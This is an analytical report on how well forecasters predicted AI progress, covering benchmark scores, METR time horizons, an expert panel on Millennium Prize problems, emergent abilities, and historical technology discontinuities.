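AI fell short of the AI Futures Project's forecast on a coding benchmark but beat its forecast for revenue, contrary to the usual complaint that AI does well on tests and disappoints in business. The project expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

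The writers pushed back their own expected dates during 2025. A later update, AI Futures Project (2026), reports that they had since moved those dates slightly earlier.

### A forecast that its author abandoned within weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR had measured a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised her median to 24 because recent progress seemed faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

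In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. One more doubling in ten months would reach Cotra's median. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

It isn't clear that the revision improved the forecast. The estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is well inside Cotra's January range and far below 100 hours. However, she was forecasting performance on tasks like METR's older ones, where the same models might score higher, so the result doesn't properly test either forecast.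 The FrontierMath forecasters did revise their forecasts too far after seeing o3.

### The expert panel and the Navier–Stokes proof

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 AI specialists, economists and policy experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In August and September 2025, it asked them whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then.

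The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

OpenAI announced a solution on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the solution shows the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex whose speed grows without limit. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

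The AI did most of the work, though people helped. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours while OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents.

Even so, the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 may earn an excellent score. Under the terms in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the question resolves Yes only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or humans with substantial AI help, found a solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. If the panel's organizers wait for that process, the 2027 question will resolve No and the 10% forecast will score 0.01. If they go by the date of the proof instead, it would score 0.81.

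Some panellists deliberately forecast when the question's formal requirements would be met, not just what AI would be able to do. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The low medians for 2027 and 2030 are therefore poor evidence of what the experts thought AI could do.

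The forecast for 2040 is harder to excuse because it allowed 15 years for both the proof and the paperwork, and the median expert still gave a 40% chance of failure. A quarter of the experts put the chance of success at 30% or lower. Many doubters argued that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence against that claim about AI's ability.

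As with driverless taxis, it was easier to predict that somebody would solve a Millennium problem than to predict who would. The optimists relied heavily on a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, solved it about 20 months after his statement.

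Metaculus forecasters were cautious too. Only 17 people gave forecasts on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), with a median of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so OpenAI's proof may not count. On a broader question by isinlor (2020), the crowd gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Problem solved would be solved by AI.

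The panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact before the proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey in April and May 2026 that repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Answers were on a scale that runs up to 10, with 8 meaning a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

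The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, 2050 as the middle date. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates can't be compared with an earlier round, so only the answers to the impact question show people changing their minds.

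AI nearly reached one of the new forecasts before the survey closed. The panel predicted the length of the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter measure than Cotra's. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the deadline for answers, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Why did some abilities come early and others late?

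Mathematics and programming may have come earlier than forecast because computers can score them automatically. A computer can easily check a numerical answer or run a piece of code, so a system can practise on an enormous number of problems and learn from each result. But Angry Birds, a game in which players launch birds at towers to knock them down, also keeps score automatically. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players by 2020, and it still hadn't by 2023. Their forecast for StarCraft was also too early.

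The explanation also fails for tasks that are hard to score automatically. Computers can't easily mark answers to questions that have no definite correct answer, yet Alexander judges that AI answered such questions well in 2022. The researchers had expected this in 2026 when asked in 2016, and in 2032 when asked in 2022. Automatic scoring probably speeds up learning, but labs also have to care about the task, and few had much reason to spend heavily on Angry Birds.

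Tolerance of error explains more of the contrast with driving. An AI that solves half the problems on a test has made measurable progress, but a car that completes only half its trips safely is useless. However, one false step can ruin a mathematical proof, yet AI systems produced proofs earlier than almost anyone expected.

I think these cases suggest that it matters more whether someone can discard a failed attempt before it does harm. OpenAI's agents could pursue thousands of bad ideas about Navier–Stokes and lose only computing time, whereas a driverless taxi can't undo a bad turn. This distinction also has exceptions. Programs that fail their tests are easy to discard, yet two groups of forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

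Capabilities that involve physical work seem to arrive later than forecast. The 2016 researchers gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and no robot had done so by early 2023. Hydrogen and air capture fit the same pattern because somebody has to build the equipment, although they aren't learned skills. But forecasts for StarCraft, which involves no physical contact with the world, were also too early, and Rodney Brooks's forecast for flexible driverless taxis, which do operate in the physical world, was about eight years too late. Physical contact slows progress, but a particular forecaster may already have allowed for the delay.

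Distinguishing test scores from services is useful when forecasting self-driving, because a company must buy cars, obtain permits and open one city at a time. Mayland argues that capabilities develop quickly but are deployed slowly. He expected robotaxis to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert on the panel expected 7.3%. But services don't always lag behind tests. AI revenue grew faster than forecast in the same year that SWE-bench scores fell short of forecasts, presumably because a software company can sell a better model to millions of existing customers as soon as it is ready.

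The accuracy of a forecast depends as much on who makes it as on which ability it concerns. Researchers answered the same questions about the same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022, and only the 2022 group consistently predicted dates that were too late. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, while the enthusiasts who answered AI Digest's survey came close on most of them. An ability arrives "early" or "late" only relative to what a particular group expected at a particular time.

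## Why can a software capability appear suddenly when the underlying skill improves gradually?

Some abilities that surprised forecasters in 2022 seemed to appear suddenly, although the underlying systems had been improving steadily for years. One reason is that small gains on each step of a long task can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Tests that give no partial credit can also hide earlier progress. Developers can speed up improvement with a new training method, then release the result to every user within days. People may also have little use for a system until they can stop supervising it.

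### Small gains over many steps

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. On a 100-step task, a system that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

In the next table, the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year.

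| Year | Success on one step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 86% |

A forecaster who tested only the whole task would see almost no progress in the first year, but by the fourth year the system would succeed on more than half of attempts. Someone who tested only single steps might think progress was coming to an end, because the yearly gain in the success rate shrinks from five percentage points to about 0.16 of a point.

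*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the longest task, in steps, that a system can complete with probability s if it gets each step right with probability p: H = ln(s) / ln(p). A system that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% the length rises to about 693 steps.

The researchers also tested language models on a task that needs almost no skill. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word per turn. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of staying correct for 15 turns. The mistakes weren't independent, because models made more of them after the researchers put wrong totals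 into the record of earlier turns. Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't show this effect.

On longer software tasks, an AI agent's hazard rate seems to fall as the task continues. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant hazard rate, which would mean that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord withdrew this model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed the decline. AI agents may be catching some of their own mistakes. The pattern could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since an agent that has gone hours without failing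 is more likely to be working on an easy one.

The p^n formula is therefore only a rough guide to real tasks, but reliability seems to matter a great deal. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that AI's time horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this mainly to AI becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

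### Did language models' abilities really jump?

Many tests mark an answer either right or wrong, and researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from the marking.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Smaller versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, which are the adjustable values in a neural network. The score of Google's LaMDA didn't jump until 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

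Results on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, illustrate the risk of giving up on a method too early. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without a major change of design, using about eight times as much computation in training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these sudden jumps in capability come from researchers' choice of measure. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the error rate, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

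"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. Small tests also explained some of the jump. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a 200-question test, but with more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models beat chance. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

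Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, prediction error fell even while scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't tell from this at what model size scores would start to rise.

Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their results on 12 tests with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also measured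 the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, and found the threshold on this continuous measure too.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a convincing explanation for some of the remaining jumps. They trained hundreds of small models to add, then tested them on longer numbers than they had practised on. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made at the start and during training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but a lab that trained only one model of each size would see a jump at the first size where its model happened to learn the general method.

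When a capability appears during training also depends partly on luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, and the others learned it at widely varying points. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

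*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) both conclude that a better measure removes some but not all of the irregularities. Most of the experiments that separate the effects of luck and size used small models, because training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so we know less about how often luck determines what the largest models can do.

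### Can a smooth measure predict the threshold?

A forecaster can see from a smooth measure that progress is happening, but she can predict when a milestone will arrive only if she knows what level it requires. In the earlier example, the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. To have even odds of completing a 100-step task, the system needs an error rate of about 0.69%, which it reaches in just under four years. If the task turns out to have 1,000 steps, the system needs an error rate of 0.069%, which takes more than seven years. Two forecasters who agree on the smooth curve but not on the length of the task could therefore differ by over three years on when the milestone will arrive.

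Partial credit can also reward results nobody wants, such as a payment with four of its five digits right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical settings the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

One group of researchers tried to predict the threshold at which models start to do better than guessing on a test. They took models that were still guessing and trained them further on examples of the test. This let weaker models cross the threshold, and more examples lowered it further. The researchers fitted a curve to these shifts to estimate when a model would cross the threshold without this extra training, given only a handful of examples in its instructions. In some cases the estimate was accurate for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If the computing power used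 to train leading models doubled every six months, that would give about a year's warning.

Researchers can also measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which lets researchers use smaller models to predict a larger model's chance of solving a given problem.

A third approach is to look inside the model for an earlier sign. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small language models would learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. Models first develop an internal component that attends to the previous word, and it appeared ahead of the copying ability by about 15% of the training run. Howe fixed the prediction rule in advance and tried it on 20 new models, 19 of which learned to copy within the predicted interval. But in an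 artificial language where the component had another use, it also appeared in all ten models that Howe had made incapable of learning to copy. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms. The method needs a known precursor, which makes it hard to apply to an ability as broad as proving theorems.

None of these methods is close to a general solution. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as training loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved.

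### New training for an existing model

A new training method can produce rapid gains because developers can apply it to a model they already have. The extra training can be short, even if the computing power and data behind that model took years to accumulate.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for correct answers. When Sinha and colleagues asked the two models to add several numbers to a running total in one turn, V3 failed at even four steps, while R1 could complete more than 100. If mistakes were independent and "complete" meant succeeding half the time, reliability per step would have to rise from below 84% to above 99.3%. R1 also writes out its reasoning, which takes more computing power per answer, so not all of the gain comes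 from training.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can substantially change a model's performance without increasing the computing power used for its original training. A forecaster who tracks only that computing power would miss the improvement.

New training can also produce a sudden jump on multi-step problems by making each step more reliable, because a model must get every step right. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models single operations in four artificial algebra systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. To explain the results, they consider a five-step problem. A model that is 30% reliable per step solves it 0.24% of the time, so 128 attempts would probably all fail. At 70% per step, the model solves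 it 17% of the time, and 128 attempts would produce more than 20 solutions on average.

In the experiments, the models' reliability on the separate steps predicted their success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The reinforcement learning lasted only 100 training steps, and it made the models worse at some problems, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that every ability has improved.

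Researchers disagree about whether such training creates abilities or brings out ones the model already had. This matters less to a forecaster, because in both cases a problem that looked unsolvable can become solvable within a single short training run. It still matters whether today's models are good enough for a known method to work. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting a model to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematics problems only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters. A method that fails on this year's models could therefore succeed on next year's without any new discovery.

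### Copying an improvement to every machine

Developers can copy a trained system at almost no cost, but manufacturers have to build each physical product separately. Goldman Sachs projected 35,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2030. Building that many would take 14 years at 2,500 cars a year, the cap in Zoox's federal exemption. A software update could reach 35,000 existing cars within days.

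Copying software shortens the time between the first working system and widespread use, though it doesn't make the first system arrive any sooner. This helps explain why AI companies' revenue exceeded forecasts while hydrogen and carbon capture, which need new equipment, fell short of theirs.

A new model that needs no more computing power than the old one can replace it on the same machines immediately. But if it needs ten times as much for each answer, those machines can handle only a tenth as many requests, and wider use has to wait for more chips and electricity. Reasoning models, which use more computing power per answer, can therefore spread more slowly than the ease of copying them suggests.

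Copies also share their flaws, so a mistake in an update can affect a whole fleet on the same day. During San Francisco's power cut in 2025, Waymo's cars sent the company's staff too many requests at once because they all ran into the same problem. A careful company therefore has a reason to release even a good update in stages.

### When supervision becomes unnecessary

A small improvement can save a lot of time if it lets people stop checking a system's work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI system's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. On average, the person spends 20 + 60 × (1 − s) minutes per task, where s is the system's success rate.

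| AI success rate | Does a person check? | Average human minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 62 |
| 50% | Yes | 50 |
| 90% | Yes | 26 |
| 99% | Yes | 20.6 |
| 99.9% | Yes | 20.1 |
| 99.9% | No | 0 |

Using a system that succeeds 30% of the time wastes time, and the break-even point is a success rate of one in three. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only about half a minute if the person keeps checking the work. But if 99.9% is reliable enough to stop checking, the person also saves the 20 minutes that checking took. When people stop checking depends on how much harm an undetected mistake would do, so they might stop checking meeting notes long before they stop checking medical doses.

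The usual time-horizon figures are a poor guide to when this will happen, because they describe tasks that AI completes only half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long as at 50%. Under Ord's original model, the horizon at 99% success would be about 1/70 as long as at 50%, a difference of about six doublings. If time horizons double every seven months, a system would therefore reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about three and a half years after it reached 50%. With a doubling time of four months, the delay would be about two years.

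Even these delays are uncertain. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. With a doubling time of four months, that difference alone moves the date by almost a year and a half.

Cost can create another threshold. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the expected cost of getting an AI agent to complete a task grows exponentially with the task's length, while the cost of human work grows in proportion to it. Suppose an agent costs $1 per hour of human work that it attempts, a person costs $100 an hour, and the agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. If its risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to about 6.6 hours long, even counting failed attempts. Halving its price extends the limit to 7.6 hours, but doubling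 the task length at which it succeeds half the time extends it to 13.3. Greater reliability can therefore make a range of jobs worth automating at about the same time.

The calculation assumes that spotting a failed attempt takes no effort, and it relies on the constant hazard rate that Ord has since abandoned. The post also suggests that much longer horizons need a breakthrough, which some people expect in 5 to 20 years. That looks too pessimistic, because the horizons METR measures have kept rising quickly.

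### Which of these mechanisms apply to driving?

A driverless car has to get a great many small decisions right, so gains in reliability compound in driving as they do in software. But driving seems to improve much more slowly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's system, compared with two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. On a 100-step task, cutting the failure rate at each step tenfold can raise success from 37% to 90%. That cut takes 3.3 doublings, which is about five and a half years at Tesla's rate but only 7 to 20 months at the faster ones. The same improvement can therefore look sudden in software but would look like years of delay in driving. METR used a different method for driving, so the comparison is rough.

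The threshold for removing supervision matters even more in driving. A taxi company with a safety driver in every car still pays for a driver, however rarely that person intervenes. Once Waymo could run cars without safety drivers, its driverless mileage in San Francisco grew almost 200-fold between 2022 and 2024. Better software was only one cause of that growth, which also depended on permits and the number of cars.

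All-or-nothing measurement explains less of the suddenness of driverless cars, because a company can track its own failure rate for years before reaching that yes-or-no milestone. Outsiders usually can't, so a launch may surprise them more than it surprises the company. A new training method could still bring rapid improvement. There is slight evidence for this from simulation, where diffusion planners kept improving after simpler ones slowed down. However, the company would have to show that the new software was safe before removing the driver, and evidence from the old version might meet only part of that requirement.

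Tesla can send the same driver-assistance update to customers across the country while each of them remains responsible for the car. If no one is supervising the car, the company has to check that the software can handle local roads, weather and traffic rules, and in some places it also needs a permit. Suppose a company's software became good enough for every American city tomorrow, but checking each city took six months and the company could check five at a time. It would need five years to open in 50 cities, even though copying the software to all of them would take days.

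Experience in one city can shorten the work in the next, and Waymo's growth from five cities to at least 13 during 2026 suggests that it does. Tesla's October plan for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is also limited to certain areas.

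## How often have real jumps happened?

Large jumps in technology have been rare, and the famous advances in AI look smaller when we compare them with earlier progress. A milestone can arrive suddenly even when the skill behind it improves steadily, so people's surprise is a poor guide to whether progress jumped. To find out, we need a record of earlier progress, which some of the newest AI tests don't yet have.

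### How to express a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for abrupt progress in past technologies. It calls a jump a discontinuity and sizes it by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to cover the same distance. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the steps. The researchers choose a measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, and collect its record values over time. For each new record they estimate the yearly rate of progress up to the previous one, and then calculate:

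discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record

The researchers call a result of at least 100 years a large discontinuity, and one between 10 and 100 years a moderate discontinuity. They also call a discontinuity robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record clearly departs from it.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a good example. The first, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, a rise of 30.8 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 researchers found a material that worked at 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a discontinuity of 140 years.

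The answer depends heavily on the rate used. From 1986 on, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, so 58 kelvin is only about ten years of progress at that rate. Later in 1987, another material reached 105 kelvin. The extra 12 kelvin would have equaled 29 years of progress at the old rate, but AI Impacts counts it as only ten, which fits an average that already includes the jump to 93 kelvin.

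### Ten large jumps, and how the researchers found them

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused large, robust discontinuities across 37 technological trends, though the project's main page gives the number of trends as 38. The table gives one measure for each event, even where the event affected several.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
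| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
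| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), 32% of the trends had at least one of these jumps. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for abrupt cases. They collected around ninety suggestions, some through a bounty for examples and some by searching for images of abrupt graphs. The investigation therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

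Sparse early data can show jumps that never happened. Two cotton-cleaning machines from 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts thinks this could easily be because it doesn't know about earlier machines, so it didn't count either as a robust jump.

The shape of the trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy ships fit a curve that rises ever more steeply toward the late 1860s, which puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. It is hard to say which curve a forecaster in the 1850s should have trusted.

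The choice of measure can also affect how revolutionary an invention looks. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 measures of a product's features, such as ship size, but in none of six measures closer to the product's main purpose. The measures in the second group are more like the ones we care about for self-driving cars. Six trends is a small sample, though. Even if 39% of such trends had a large jump, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in six.

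### Chess, image recognition and Go

AI Impacts' study included two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from a Swedish association that has chess programs play each other on standard hardware. The best rating rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a jump of four years' progress in 2008 stands out. That jump came partly from the association switching to faster computers in the same year that a strong new program appeared. IBM's Deep Blue reached a famous milestone during this steady rise, when it beat the world champion in 1997.

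In image recognition, the best-known advance is AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet contest in 2012. Every earlier entrant had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the improvement at three years of progress if errors fall in a straight line, four if they fall by a constant percentage each year, and six if the reciprocal of the error rate rises in a straight line. However, the contest had run only twice before, and two results are too few to make a reliable forecast or to be sure that AlexNet broke a trend. AlexNet was also still far less accurate than the better of two human testers, who got 5.1% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

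Go, a board game that had resisted the methods used for chess, looked more like a jump. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, won all five formal games against the European champion Fan Hui, and the president of the British Go Association called this a "large, sudden jump in strength". Just before AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that hardware explained much of the jump. The largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, more than any earlier Go program he knew of. Additional hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and he estimates that its smallest version was at most slightly better than the best existing programs. He accepts that the victory may have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance.

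Some people did forecast that computers would beat the best Go players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, thought victory was about a decade away, but Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, told Brundage about a year before it happened that it would take five years at most. The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated from past progress and expected superhuman play in four years. Brundage judges him one year off. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, which would make Yamashita two years too early. She reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to superhuman play.

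### FrontierMath: from 2% to 25% in weeks

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished, very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of this jump, because it needs at least two earlier results to define a trend. With hindsight, we can draw a straight line from 2% to 40.7%, the best score at the end of 2025. That line passes 25% around the end of July 2025, so OpenAI's announcement came about seven months ahead of that trend.

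The version that customers could use was less surprising. Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 and found a score of about 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*. The same line gives 14% for that month. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen, who had said that the higher score came in "aggressive test-time compute settings". This means that the model used far more computing power on each answer, so some of the jump came from the decision to use more.

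AI Digest's survey showed that forecasters didn't expect o3's score. But a series of equally large jumps did not follow, since Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025. The table shows some of the scores since then. The last column shows the number of problems solved divided by the number unsolved, which is often a better scale for a score that can't go above 100%.

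| Date | Model | Score | Solved per unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | 0.05 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.14 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |

The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first and last scores come from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), whose article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

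Between July and March the score rose by about 4.1 percentage points a month. At that rate the next 59.6 points would have taken more than 14 months, but they took six, so GPT-6 Astra was about eight months ahead of the trend. On the other scale, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems had been doubling every 2.3 months and then doubled six times in six months, which also puts the model about eight months ahead. Progress sped up, but by AI Impacts' standards this is a tiny discontinuity.

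Even those eight months are uncertain, because the test changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That leaves 41 problems, so 97.6% means 40 of them. Mistakes in the old version could get correct answers marked wrong, so earlier scores probably understated the models' ability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original 48 problems, or 38%. In the extreme case where all 18 were among the 29 that Epoch AI left unchanged, its score on those 29 was 62%.

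GPT-5.4 Pro's March score on FrontierMath shows no sign that OpenAI's access to some of the problems gave it an unfair advantage. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but the model solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see.

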